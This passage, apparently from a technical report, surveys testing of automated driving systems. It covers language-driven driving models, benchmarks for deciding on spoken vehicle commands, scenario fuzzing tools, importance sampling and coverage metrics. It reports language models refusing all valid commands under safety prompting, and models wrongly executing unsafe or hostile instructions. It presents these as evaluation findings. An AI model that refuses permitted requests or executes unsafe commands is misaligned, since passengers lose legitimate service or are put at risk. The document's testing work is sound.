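The instruction tag made SimLingo follow only 3.2 percentage points more of the safe commands, but it added 100 collisions on the unsafe routes. Traffic violations fell slightly, from 60 to 57, so an oracle that counted only violations would have rated the version with 166 collisions as better.

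SimLingo completed no lane changes from spoken-style instructions on the following routes, so the 83% its developers had reported for lane changes in an open-loop test was a poor guide to what the car would do. The two figures come from different scenes and scoring rules. Some lane changes may have failed only because the car had already failed an earlier command, but SimLingo got at least 80% of its turns right, so it must have reached many of the lane changes.

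This weakness also affects the safety results, because a car that can't change lanes on command will appear to refuse every dangerous lane change. Xie and colleagues therefore interpret a car's responses to unsafe commands only if it can follow safe ones.

### What made the newer model safer

SafeDriveVLA chooses one of three modes before choosing an action. In "strict" mode it carries out the command at once, in "cautious" mode it follows the command while giving way to hazards, and in "fallback" mode it overrides the command. The model chooses the mode using a second network's prediction of how the scene would develop over the next 2.5 seconds if the car did exactly as told.

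In one run, the user told the car to stay in its lane and hold 8 m/s (29 km/h) whatever happened. When an obstacle blocked the lane, the model switched to fallback, braked to 3.4 m/s and steered around the obstacle. It then returned to 8.9 m/s, so it suspended the command only as long as necessary.

The researchers also trained the same basic model without these additions.

| Version | Safe commands followed | Collisions | Traffic violations |
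|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 55.1% | 46 | 47 |
| With modes | 59.8% | 40 | 10 |
| With modes and prediction | 83.0% | 38 | 9 |

The modes mostly reduced violations, and the prediction mostly improved following. Neither made much difference to collisions. The basic model already had 14 fewer collisions than the safest version of SimLingo, and adding both removed only 8 more.

With five times as much training data, the basic model's driving score on the unsafe routes rose from 70.6 to 79.2, but the share of safe commands it followed fell from 65.3% to 55.1%. Part of the apparent gain in safety may have come from the model following fewer commands. Developers who tested only the unsafe routes would not have seen that drop and could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

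SafeDriveVLA may have benefited in the same way. On the following routes, it missed the requested speed by 4.28 m/s (15 km/h) on average, compared with 1.44 m/s for SimLingo. The 83% figure leaves out speed commands, yet some of the unsafe commands are about speed. A car that responds poorly to "increase the speed" is safer when a pedestrian is crossing, whether or not it has noticed the pedestrian. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the speed error as a limitation, but they would need to compare safe and unsafe speed commands separately to rule out this explanation.

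The mode labels are also rough, because the researchers derived them from how an expert program drove, not why. Under their rules for following a road, a car that brakes at 2.1 m/s² for a yellow light is labeled cautious, then fallback once it has stopped at the line, although it is only waiting. The model's choice matched the label in 90.2% of 600 test frames, but in only 77% of those with a left-turn command.

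Xie and colleagues tested four other models on the recorded scenes, and all four scored lower with the conflicting turn commands, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to SimLingo. AutoVLA's driving score fell from 88.2 to 70.7 out of 100. CuriousVLA's score dropped the least, from 90.6 to 84.4. The researchers didn't run SafeDriveVLA on these scenes.

SimLingo's driving score fell by 19.7 points and SafeDriveVLA's by 10.8 when the same routes were run with hostile instructions. The test used only 15 routes, so a few runs could change these averages noticeably. People who want to misuse a car would also keep trying new wordings, which a fixed list of instructions can't represent.

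### Decisions about spoken commands

Passengers also give commands that don't concern steering or speed, such as asking a car to unlock its doors or switch off a driver-assistance feature. Whether the car should comply depends on who is speaking and what the car is doing. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can make this decision before the car acts.

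Each of their 202 scenarios gives the model a written command, the speaker's role, whether the car has authenticated the speaker, the vehicle's state and the functions available. The model chooses one of seven decisions:

| Decision | Scenarios | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | 41 | The request is safe, clear, authorised and possible |
| Refuse | 57 | It is unsafe or the speaker lacks authority |
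| Clarify | 20 | It is ambiguous or incomplete |
| Require confirmation | 20 | It may be acceptable, but safety, access or privacy calls for an explicit yes |
| Require manual control | 20 | The driver should do it with the car's own controls |
| Emergency response | 16 | Someone needs urgent help |
| No tool call | 28 | The car doesn't have the function |

For example, if a passenger in a parked car says "unlock all doors", the car should ask for confirmation. If the driver says "turn off lane assist" at motorway speed, the car should leave the driver to turn it off by hand.

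The researchers counted how often each model chose the expected decision. They also counted needless refusals of the 41 valid commands and wrongful executions, in which the model immediately approved a command when it should have done something else.

| Model | Expected decision | Wrongful executions (of 161) | Needless refusals (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 | 1 |
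| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 | 0 |

No model avoided wrongful execution. The larger Llama model made the expected decision much more often than the smaller one, but it also wrongly approved almost four times as many commands, which the first column alone does not show. The differences among the top three models are too small to rank them. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the two Llama models are small, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

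A further experiment shows why test results should include needless refusals. Afroze and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B three kinds of guidance. With general advice about vehicle safety, the model never wrongly executed a command, but it refused all 41 valid ones. It made the expected decision in 57 of 202 scenarios (28.2%), the same score as a program that always answered "refuse". With detailed rules for choosing among the seven decisions, it refused only 17 valid commands but wrongly executed 6 others.

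The benchmark assumes that the car has transcribed the speech correctly and knows who is speaking, so it doesn't measure errors in either. The researchers assigned the expected decisions themselves, without independent annotators. Wrongly changing the temperature counts the same as wrongly opening a door. The three stronger models recognised all 16 emergencies, but the test ends with the decision, so it doesn't cover how the car should drive with a sick passenger on board.

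### Judging the words and judging the scene

Some commands are dangerous in themselves, and others only because of the traffic. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) handles these in two steps. It uses Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each of a set of predefined answers instead of writing text.

When the passenger speaks, Jev estimates the probability p that the command explicitly asks the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law:

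- If p is at least 0.8, the car refuses.
- If p is at least 0.2 but below 0.8, it holds the command until the user clarifies it.
- If p is below 0.2, it accepts the command, unless the remark has nothing to do with driving.

The researchers tested this on 138 commands in English and Chinese. Jev blocked all 23 unsafe ones, such as requests to tailgate or run a red light, and none of the 105 safe ones. The other 10 were borderline requests with no agreed answer, and Jev held 30% of them for clarification and refused none. With only 23 unsafe commands, a model that let one in ten through would still have about a 9% chance of blocking them all. The researchers also didn't test whether asking for clarification helped, because the simulation doesn't carry out held commands.

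"Move to the left lane" passes this first step because the words are harmless. In the second step, a separate model predicts what would happen over the next two seconds for each action the car could take, and Jev uses these predictions to choose an action. In one replay of recorded motorway traffic, a car was approaching in the left lane at 18 m/s (65 km/h) when the passenger asked to move there. Without the predictions, Jev changed lanes at once and crashed 0.95 seconds later, but with them it waited 1.5 seconds and then moved over safely. A test that allowed only "execute" or "refuse" could have marked this successful delay as wrong.

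In simulated motorway merges, the learned predictions reduced the number of cars that crashed from 130 of 500 (26.0%) to 12 (2.4%). A simple forecast in which every other vehicle keeps its speed and heading reduced the crash rate almost as much, to 2.8%. But with the simple forecast, the car stopped in only 90 of 100 cases when the passenger asked it to, because the forecast often predicted that the car behind would hit it if it slowed down. With the learned predictions, which include other drivers' reactions, the car stopped in all 100.

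Eight of the 12 remaining crashes involved a car stuck near the end of the slip road, where every available action had looked dangerous for several steps. If a test requires a safe fallback, testers therefore need to confirm that one exists and start the scenario early enough for the car to reach it.

The time a model takes to decide also affects whether it can respond safely. Given the same predictions as Jev, the language model GPT-6-luna crashed even less often, in 0.6% of cases, but it took 2.2 seconds per decision instead of 0.25. The simulator paused during each decision, so the delay caused no crashes. In the yellow-light scenario, a car that waited 2.2 seconds before braking would have only 14 m left to stop and would need to brake at 6.7 m/s², compared with 2.3 m/s² after a 0.25-second delay.

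### Limits that the model cannot override

Jev had instructions not to choose an action with a predicted danger if a safe one was available. In the merging test, it complied in 98.7% of such decisions. Qu and colleagues point out that a fixed filter on Jev's choices would be easy to add. Afroze and colleagues also conclude that a language model should not have the final say and separate software should check permissions and the vehicle's state before anything moves.

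*VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes such a layer in a simulated city where language models drive cars and serve passengers played by another language model. Even if the driving model decides to do so, the software blocks it from opening a door or the boot while the car is moving, or playing video during a drive. The driving model also has a written guide on how to refuse such requests and what to offer instead: stopping before a door opens, or playing music or radio instead of video.

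A hard limit is easy to test because a single violation shows that the car doesn't enforce it. The tester can request the forbidden action at many speeds, including very low ones. The exact boundary also matters, because a rule that blocks the doors at any speed above zero could trap a passenger in a burning car rolling at 1 km/h. The car therefore also has to brake to a stop when someone urgently needs to get out.

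VehicleArena's scoring handles refusals less well. A separate model grades each passenger request from A to F. It accepts a refusal as resolving the request only if the vehicle lacks the necessary equipment. If a passenger asks to open the door at 40 km/h, a correct refusal could get the lowest grade because the vehicle has the equipment, unless the grader treats the request as invalid. The nine driving models loaded the guide on refusals in only 18 of 1,008 model-task combinations, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well they refuse.

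The benchmark can also penalise a car for obeying a harmless request. It sets each deadline by timing a run in which ordinary simulation software drives the car without passenger requests, then normally adding 10 seconds. One passenger wanted the car to cover the last 100 m at under 10 km/h. That takes at least 36 seconds, compared with 9 seconds at 40 km/h, and the difference exceeds the 10-second margin.

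When Yang and colleagues removed the passenger, the model Kimi-K3 completed 59.8% of trips, up from 48.2%. In 9 of the 21 tasks it completed only without the passenger, the passenger had asked the car to drive slowly, a matching speed command had followed, and the car had then missed the deadline. A test with commands that slow the car down should extend the deadline or have the car warn the passenger that they will arrive late.

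### Settings as standing commands

A user can also give a command once and leave it in force for months. If someone selects a fast driving style in a menu, the car applies it at every junction, including ones the user never had in mind. A setting with k values multiplies the number of paths to test in a command tree by k, so three driving styles would increase the earlier tree from 243 paths to 729.

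The ranking of harm, rules and commands gives a simple criterion for a speed setting. The car's target should be

v_target = min(v_user, v_limit, v_safe)

where v_user is the speed the user chose, v_limit is the legal limit and v_safe is the highest speed at which the car can still stop for a hazard it might meet. Suppose the user chose 60 km/h, the limit is 50, and a parked van hides part of the pavement, so that only 30 is safe. The car should drive at 30 past the van and then return to 50. The tester needs to check the return as well, or a car that always crawls will pass.

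At the yellow light, a fast driving style may affect whether the car crosses or stops from 40 m away, where it can lawfully do either, but not from 45 m.

Tesla's "rolling stop" setting put the user's preference above a rule. It was part of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a driver-assistance system that was not an ADS because it needed an attentive driver. Drivers could turn on rolling stops in the profile settings. The car would then roll through junctions with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), but only if seven conditions held, according to Hill (2022).

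Tesla released the function in October 2020. The company met twice with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The recall covered 53,822 vehicles (NHTSA, 2022), and Tesla removed the function with a software update.

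Tesla knew of no crashes that the rolling-stop function had caused. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues". But in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla called the function a defect related to motor vehicle safety. A test oracle that checked only for harm would probably have passed the rolling stop in most runs, whereas one that checked the stop-sign rule would have failed it every time. The user's choice and the seven conditions did not make breaking the rule acceptable.

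A much larger recall followed in February 2023, for faults that went well beyond a single setting. Fortune (2023) reported that it covered all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta because the system could go straight from turn-only lanes, fail to stop completely and exceed speed limits.

Tesla has since introduced faster driving profiles, including one called "Mad Max" in October 2025. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles and cites three videos. The agency hasn't decided whether to grant it, and its summary doesn't mention driving profiles. If the allegation is true, the cause could be a driving profile, a misread sign or a missing map entry. A tester could narrow down the cause by running the car through the same school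 zone under every available profile. If it exceeds the limit only under the faster ones, the software is ranking the setting above the rule.

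## How testers search for scenarios that make the vehicle fail

Before deployment, testers have no complaints to guide their search, as the tester did in the school-zone case, and they have to find failures among far more scenarios than anyone can run. The command tree described earlier needed almost 16 million runs even with only four values for each parameter.

Testers therefore use a search program that runs some scenarios, measures how close each one came to a failure, and spends the remaining time on variations of those that came closest. This is a form of **fuzzing**, in which a program repeatedly alters the inputs to software to make it fail. Ordinary software can process hundreds of inputs per second, but a single driving scenario can take tens of seconds, as Li, Dai and colleagues point out in *VioHawk* (2024), which describes a search tool of that name. Choosing which input to run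 next therefore matters much more in driving tests than in ordinary fuzzing.

### The search loop

Many of these tools use a genetic algorithm, which borrows its steps from breeding:

1. Generate a set of scenarios at random.
2. Run each one and record the trace.
3. Compute from the trace how close the car came to breaking the rule, for example with robustness.
4. Save every scenario in which the car broke it.
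5. Select scenarios as parents, favouring those that came closest.
6. Make new scenarios by changing some of the parents' values (mutation) or mixing values from two parents (crossover).
7. Go back to step 2 until the time runs out.

Suppose an ADS brakes for a yellow light only if decelerating at 2 m/s² is enough to stop at the line, and otherwise holds its speed. At 50 km/h, it stops if it is at least 48.2 m from the line and drives on if it is closer. It travels 41.7 m during a 3-second yellow, so it crosses on red if it was between 41.7 and 48.2 m away when the light turned yellow. The tester doesn't know this. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the car never reacts to the pedestrian.

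The tester wants a run in which the car crosses on red and hits the pedestrian. The search varies the car's distance to the line and the moment the pedestrian steps into the car's path. Each run has two margins, both measured in seconds. The first is how long before red the car crosses the line, and the second is the time between the car and the pedestrian on the crossing. The score is the larger margin, so it falls below zero only if both failures happen.

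| Run | Distance | Pedestrian steps out | Margin before red | Gap to pedestrian | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 6.0 s | 0.84 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 40 m | 6.0 s | 0.12 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 30 m | 4.5 s | 0.84 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 40 m | 4.5 s | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 50 m | 4.5 s | car stops | car stops | dropped |
| 6 | 45 m | 4.0 s | −0.24 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 45 m | 3.5 s | −0.24 | −0.42 | −0.24 |

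Runs 2 and 3 each change one value of run 1, and both score better. Run 4 combines the distance from run 2 with the start time from run 3. Run 5 moves the car too far back, so it stops at the line and the search drops that variant. In run 6, the car crosses on red and misses the pedestrian by 0.08 seconds, and in run 7 it hits them.

Run 5 also shows how easily a search can miss a fault. A tester who tried only 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 m would never see the car run the light.

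In run 7, the car is only 1.4 m from the crossing when the pedestrian steps out, too late for braking to help. The collision still counts against the ADS because the car should have stopped at the light. A search that rewarded only collisions could just as well return a scenario in which the car approaches from 40 m away and crosses lawfully, but the pedestrian steps out 6 m in front of it at 2.8 seconds. Stopping from 50 km/h takes 12 m even when the car brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay, so testers would learn nothing from that crash about how the ADS responds to pedestrians.

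Testers can restrict how the search controls other road users so that the car has a chance to react. Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023) do this in *SCENORITA* by setting limits on time, speed and location, although their main aim was not to judge precisely which violations were avoidable. Running a reference driver through each crash afterwards is a stricter check of whether it was avoidable.

### Searching for broken traffic laws

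Early search tools mostly looked for collisions. AV-Fuzzer, for example, favors scenarios in which the car comes close to other vehicles, so running a red light without hitting anyone does not in itself raise a scenario's score. Chi and colleagues describe LawBreaker, the source of the Article 38 formulas discussed earlier, as the first framework designed specifically to test an ADS for violations of traffic law.

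LawBreaker first splits each formula into the ways it can be violated. A rule of the form "always, if a or b, then c" is violated if a happens without c or if b happens without c. A car can break the yellow-light rule by not moving on when it has already reached the line, or by not stopping when it had room. The search keeps the most promising scenario for each type of violation it hasn't yet triggered, and drops a type from its list once a run triggers it. This stops the search from spending all its time on the easiest violation.

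Sun and colleagues used LawBreaker to test versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Apollo, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator. Apollo violated 14 Chinese traffic laws, and 173 of the test cases also caused accidents. Version 6.0 had more accidents than version 5.0 (96 against 77) because it drove more aggressively, which the researchers attribute to its use of deep learning. They gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects, so none of these failures came from errors in detecting those objects.

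Not all the violations were dangerous. In some runs, the car broke a formula by staying still at a green light or hesitating at a yellow one. A search follows each formula as written, including any mistakes, so the faults in the right-turn formulas affect this experiment too.

The feedback also helped only a little. With 420 scenarios per attempt for each method, LawBreaker triggered an average of 23 of 82 possible violations across three road situations and both versions of Apollo, while random generation triggered 20. Writing the laws as formulas probably contributed more to the result than the genetic algorithm did.

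LawBreaker took its scenario language from AVUnit, a testing framework that Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe in *Specification-based Autonomous Driving System Testing*. AVUnit has one search for failures and another that tries to violate a specification in as many different ways as possible. The team also tested Apollo in LGSVL and found 19 kinds of issues, which indicated that Apollo struggled with complex junctions and lane changes.

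### Telling the search what to change

A score identifies a promising scenario but doesn't show which of its many values to change. VioHawk uses a map to choose the changes. At each moment, it marks the areas the car may not legally enter, such as the junction during a red light, and calculates everywhere the car could physically go next. It then adds, moves or slows other vehicles to block the lawful part of that space.

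In one scenario found this way, Apollo 7.0 overtook across double yellow lines. Its code checked for single solid lines before allowing a lane change, but not for double ones.

Li, Dai and colleagues tested the method on 42 scenarios in which they already knew Apollo 7.0 would break a law. They gave each tool a simple starting version of each scenario and three hours to find the violation.

| Tool | Violations found (of 42) |
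|---|---|
| VioHawk | 40 |
| ABLE | 13 |
| LawBreaker | 9 |
| SAMOTA | 6 |
| AutoFuzz | 3 |
| DriveFuzz | 0 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 0 |

The comparison somewhat favours VioHawk, because its developers assembled the 42 scenarios and four of the other tools were designed to find collisions or violations of very simple laws. All nine of LawBreaker's successes involved red or yellow lights, which its own formulas covered.

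A violation existed in every case where a search failed to find one. In one scenario with a turn at a red light, LawBreaker ran 203 variations without finding a violation, while VioHawk found one in 13. A developer who had only LawBreaker's result might have reported 203 passes. A search that finds no failure is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tester knows how good the search is. Testers can measure this by planting known faults in a copy of the ADS and counting how many the search detects.

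Blocking the car's lawful space can also create unfair tests, in which the car has no way to obey the law. The vehicles that VioHawk adds follow their lanes and obey traffic lights, which helps keep the scenes plausible, but the tester still needs to confirm that the car could have stayed within the law by braking or waiting.

### Many failures, few faults

The faulty ADS in the yellow-light example runs the light at every whole-metre distance from 42 to 48 m. A search in 1 m steps could report seven violations, and one with finer steps could report seven hundred, but a developer could fix them all by changing one braking threshold.

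Huai and colleagues tried to remove such duplicates from the results of scenoRITA, their search tool, by grouping violations with similar features. They counted 1,146 unique violations in Apollo with scenoRITA, 7 with AV-Fuzzer and 37 with AutoFuzz. But scenoRITA also checks for speeding, unsafe lane changes, fast acceleration and hard braking, whereas the other two check only for collisions or leaving the road. It also puts 10 to 30 other road users or obstacles in each scenario, while the others use at most four. Much of the difference may therefore come from checking for more kinds of violation in busier traffic.

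A genetic algorithm can settle too early on one kind of scenario and produce duplicates. Chi and colleagues found that LawBreaker gave some vehicles identical paths in different scenarios. Their tool, ROMAN, generates new scenarios with a neural network trained on 12,800 LawBreaker scenarios. The training favours violations that a language model rated as severe and common.

ROMAN was tested on Apollo 8.0 in the CARLA simulator. At junctions of two-way roads, its scenarios contained 6.41 violations on average, 7.91% more than those of ABLE, which also uses a neural network to generate scenarios, and 55.96% more than LawBreaker's. On the other three road types, ROMAN's scenarios contained 1% to 12% more violations than ABLE's and 5% to 135% more than LawBreaker's. ROMAN produced violations of all 81 legal clauses in the test. ABLE produced no overtaking violation in ten hours, another case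 in which a failed search is better evidence of the tool's limits than of the car's safety.

The number of violations in a scenario is a poor measure of how many faults the ADS has, because a single mistake, such as entering a blocked junction, can break several clauses at once. One ROMAN scenario contained 22 violations. A developer needs to trace the violations back to their causes before deciding how serious the problem is.

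### Reaching the situations a rule is about

A search can also waste time on scenarios in which the rule never applies. If the car never meets a cyclist, it passes every test of how to overtake one, because the "if" part of the formula stays false. Random traffic seldom creates the unusual situations that some rules cover.

Testers can build scenarios from the text of traffic rules. *TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to read rules from the Texas Driver Handbook and fill in a short form stating the type of road, the road users, their positions and the car's expected behaviour. Software then looked for a matching place on a map in the CARLA driving simulator. GPT-4 filled in the form without errors for 90 of 98 rules. Even after the researchers added missing signs and railway tracks, CARLA could stage only 54 of the rules, which gave 217 scenarios on eight maps.

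The scenarios exposed about 700 issues in four driving systems (LAV, MMFN, Auto and Autoware), including runs in which the car's only failure was not reaching its destination within 60 seconds. The researchers reported four underlying causes, including Autoware's failure to detect stationary objects and MMFN's errors in estimating its own position. They could not compare TARGET with a similar tool from start to finish because the alternatives needed people to translate or simplify the rules first.

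Some of the scenarios may also not represent their rules. Students watched 75 of them and judged that 50 matched the rule at least partly. TARGET doesn't change a scenario in response to what the car does, so its scenarios would work better as a starting point for a search than as a replacement for one.

*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) starts from a formula instead of a sentence. It lists the distinct ways the formula's condition can become true, then creates starting positions and routes for each. In tests of two neural driving models, InterFuser and TransFuser++, in the CARLA simulator, STADA reached 12 of 15 possible configurations with 80 runs per model. The best alternative, random traffic with ten times as many other vehicles, reached 5.

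These figures count situations reached, not rules broken. Better placement also can't show how safely a car performs a manoeuvre that it never attempts. In this experiment, one rule concerned overtaking through the opposing lane, and neither model would do this even when STADA gave it a route through that lane.

### When every car runs the software under test

The reviews of simulated accidents described earlier found that scripted vehicles cause many of the crashes. Scripted vehicles also can't reproduce a situation in which two automated cars keep reacting to each other. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with EVITA, a tool that puts the same ADS in control of every car, so a scripted car can't be the cause of a collision.

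EVITA looks for scenarios in which cars often change their planned paths because of another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. It rewards these changes instead of rewarding collisions directly, and it favours changes that differ from those in earlier scenarios. It also uses as few cars as possible so that developers can understand what happened.

The researchers compared EVITA with DoppelTest, which also tests several automated cars together but rewards violations directly. On Apollo, EVITA produced 53 collisions of 14 types and DoppelTest 30 of 4 types, where a type is a combination of the point of impact, the relative speed and the angle. EVITA also found more types than DoppelTest on all five maps used to test FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner.

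Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results support this, but the Apollo results fit less well. On Apollo, DoppelTest triggered slightly more types of interaction than EVITA but found fewer types of collision, so something else about EVITA's scenarios must have contributed to the variety of its collisions.

A street where every vehicle runs the same software is unrealistic in most places today, so the test is more relevant to a depot or pick-up area where many robotaxis from one company meet. It can't replace tests with human drivers, who make different mistakes.

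### Old versions of open systems

Researchers often use Apollo because its code is open, but they usually test an older version. When Li, Dai and colleagues assembled their 42 scenarios, they started from 27 traffic laws that earlier researchers had seen Apollo 5.5 or 6.0 violate. They could reproduce violations of only 10 of these laws on Apollo 7.0. Developers had fixed the faults behind three others, and the published videos and reports lacked enough detail to recreate violations of the other 14.

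The same researchers found violations of nine further laws in Apollo 7.0, and violations of eight of those laws recurred in Apollo 8.0. A developer can't assume that an update has removed a fault, or that an old list of failures describes the current version. If testers save every failing scenario in a form that others can run, developers can check both.

The published numbers are therefore more useful for comparing search tools than for judging the cars now on the road. A search that works well on Apollo may also do worse on an ADS that uses one neural network for both perception and planning, because VioHawk's advantage comes from blocking the car's path, and such an ADS may fail for reasons unrelated to where other vehicles are.

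### Estimating how often failures happen

A search can't provide an accident rate. LawBreaker's 173 accidents in about 10,000 scenarios (1.7%) don't show how often Apollo would crash at junctions, because the algorithm favoured scenarios that brought the vehicle closer to failure, and nobody knows how often those scenarios would occur on real roads.

To estimate a rate, the tester has to draw scenarios with known probabilities. The simplest method is to draw them as often as they occur in real traffic. Suppose a pedestrian steps out dangerously late in 1 of every 1,000 approaches to a junction, and the car hits them in 20% of those cases and never hits anyone otherwise. The true collision rate is

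0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002

or 2 in 10,000 approaches. In 1,000 simulated approaches, the tester would have an 82% chance of seeing no collision at all.

**Importance sampling** makes the dangerous cases more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Each run i gets a weight

wᵢ = (probability in real traffic) / (probability in the simulation)

and the estimated rate is

(1 / N) × Σ wᵢ xᵢ

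where N is the number of runs and xᵢ is 1 if run i ended in a collision and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the tester makes the pedestrian step out late in half of the 1,000 runs. About 100 of those 500 runs end in a collision. Each has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

(100 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.0002

which is the true rate. The typical error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Drawing scenarios at their natural frequency would take roughly 555,000 runs to achieve the same precision.

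The correction is only as accurate as the real-world probabilities it uses. If pedestrians actually step out late in 1 of 500 approaches, the true rate is twice the estimate. The tester needs traffic data to get this number right, and the simulator can't provide that data.

The estimate can also be unstable if a collision happens in a kind of run where the tester didn't expect one. An ordinary run, in which nobody steps out late, has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or almost 2. If one of those 500 runs ended in a collision, the estimate would jump from 0.0002 to 0.0022, eleven times as high. The tester would then need many more ordinary runs to find out whether that crash was a fluke.

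The estimated failure rate doesn't account for conditions that the simulation never samples, however dangerous they are. If the car also fails when low sun hides the traffic light, but every simulated run takes place at noon, the estimate will be too low and nothing in the results will reveal it. A search across different times of day might find that failure first. The tester could then add low sun to the sampling, weighted by how often it occurs on the roads where the car will drive.

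## What scenario coverage measures and what it misses

If nobody makes the height of the sun a parameter, no search will vary it, and no coverage figure will fall because it is missing. **Coverage** is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised:

coverage = items tested / items on the list

The list can contain parameter values, road types, rules or commands, so "95% coverage" means little until the tester says what is on it.

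According to *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024), earlier researchers asked for a coverage measure that yields a percentage and can reach 100% in practice. Kilometres driven don't qualify because they have no upper limit, and failures found don't qualify because nobody knows the total. Nor do concrete scenarios, because there are practically infinitely many. Testers therefore group scenarios, but a group can count as tested even if it contains an untested scenario in which the vehicle would fail.

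| What the list contains | What 100% means | A failure that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter bins | At least one run used each value or range of each parameter | The car runs the light only at 50 km/h from 45 m, and no run combined the two |
| Combinations of parameters | Every pair (or triple) of values occurred together in some run | The failure needs one more parameter to have a particular value |
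| ODD attributes | The tests included every listed condition, such as rain, night and roundabouts | Low sun hides the yellow light, and the list doesn't mention the sun |
| Situations | A run started from every cell in a grid of starting situations | The car passes from 41 m and fails from 45 m, and both belong to the same cell |
| Rules exercised | Every rule applied to the car at least once | The car keeps every rule and hits a pedestrian it should have seen |
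| Command branches | The user gave every command at every decision point | The user says "stop here" and takes it back two seconds later, between decision points |

### Every value tested, one collision missed

Take the faulty ADS from the search example, which brakes for a yellow light only if 2 m/s² is enough to stop at the line, and which never reacts to pedestrians. The tester chooses three speeds (40, 50 and 60 km/h), three distances (20, 45 and 70 m) and three behaviours for the pedestrian, who stays on the kerb, steps into the car's path after 3.5 seconds or does so after 6 seconds. Three runs are enough to use all nine values:

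| Speed | Distance | Pedestrian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 45 m | Steps out at 3.5 s | The car stops at the line |
| 50 km/h | 20 m | Steps out at 6 s | The car crosses on yellow after 1.4 s |
| 60 km/h | 70 m | Stays on the kerb | The car stops at the line |

The three runs cover 100% of the values of each parameter, and the car passes every run. But at 50 km/h from 45 m it would cross on red, and it would hit a pedestrian who stepped out at 3.5 seconds. That combination of speed, distance and timing is the only one of the 27 that ends in a collision. The three runs cover only a third of the pairs of values and a ninth of the triples.

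**Pairwise testing** requires every pair of values from two different parameters to occur together in at least one run, which takes nine runs here. One of them must combine 50 km/h with 45 m. The red-light violation depends only on those two parameters, so an oracle that checks the signal is certain to catch the fault. The collision also depends on a third parameter, the pedestrian's behaviour. The pedestrian might stay on the kerb in that run, so an oracle that checks only for collisions may pass all nine.

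The savings grow with the number of parameters. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with four parameters, two with three values each and two with two values each. That makes 36 combinations before a constraint rules some out, and nine tests cover all the allowed pairs. The earlier example of eight parameters with four values each has 65,536 combinations. Covering every pair there takes at least 16 tests, and ordinary tools can do it in a few dozen. Covering every triple takes at least 64.

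Production teams seldom go further than this. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) report in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* that most coverage arguments count factors one at a time, or at most two or three together.

Where a value falls within its bin matters too. With bins of 20–40 m and 40–60 m, a tester who used only the edges would try 20, 40 and 60 m and never see the car run the light at 50 km/h. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires tests at the bin edges and at any safety-relevant "kinks", points where the right behaviour changes. One kink here is at 41.7 m, beyond which the car has to stop, and a run from 42 m would expose the fault.

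*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes another common procedure, in which testers first cover combinations of parameter ranges, then draw exact values from each range, group the results and keep the centre of each group as the final test. This could miss a failure that occurs at the edge of a group.

### A coverage index of 1.0

Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a Scenario Coverage Index and reported a perfect score. They ran 1,024 simulations of the autopilot built into CARLA and described the scenarios with five parameters:

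| Parameter | Range | Bins | Bins tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 20–50 km/h | 7 | 7 |
| Speed of the pedestrian or cyclist | 0.5–2.5 m/s | 5 | 5 |
| Approach angle | 30–100° | 8 | 8 |
| Starting distance | 10–50 m | 9 | 9 |
| Time of appearance | 0–5 s | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, the index is the average of the five fractions:

SCI = (7/7 + 5/5 + 8/8 + 9/9 + 6/6) / 5 = 1.0

Chandra Shekar and Arab interpret this as comprehensive exploration of the parameter space. However, the bins form 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, so 1,024 runs could test at most 6.8% of them. Half of the runs were encounters between vehicles, where pedestrian or cyclist speed presumably doesn't apply. The other 512 could test at most 3.4% of the combinations.

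Nine well-chosen runs would have been enough for the same score, because no parameter has more than nine bins. The index would therefore be the same for those nine runs as for 1,024, or for all 15,120. This also weakens the comparison with expert-written scenarios, which scored 0.68, and template-based scenarios, which scored 0.82, because either set could have reached 1.0 with a handful of extra runs.

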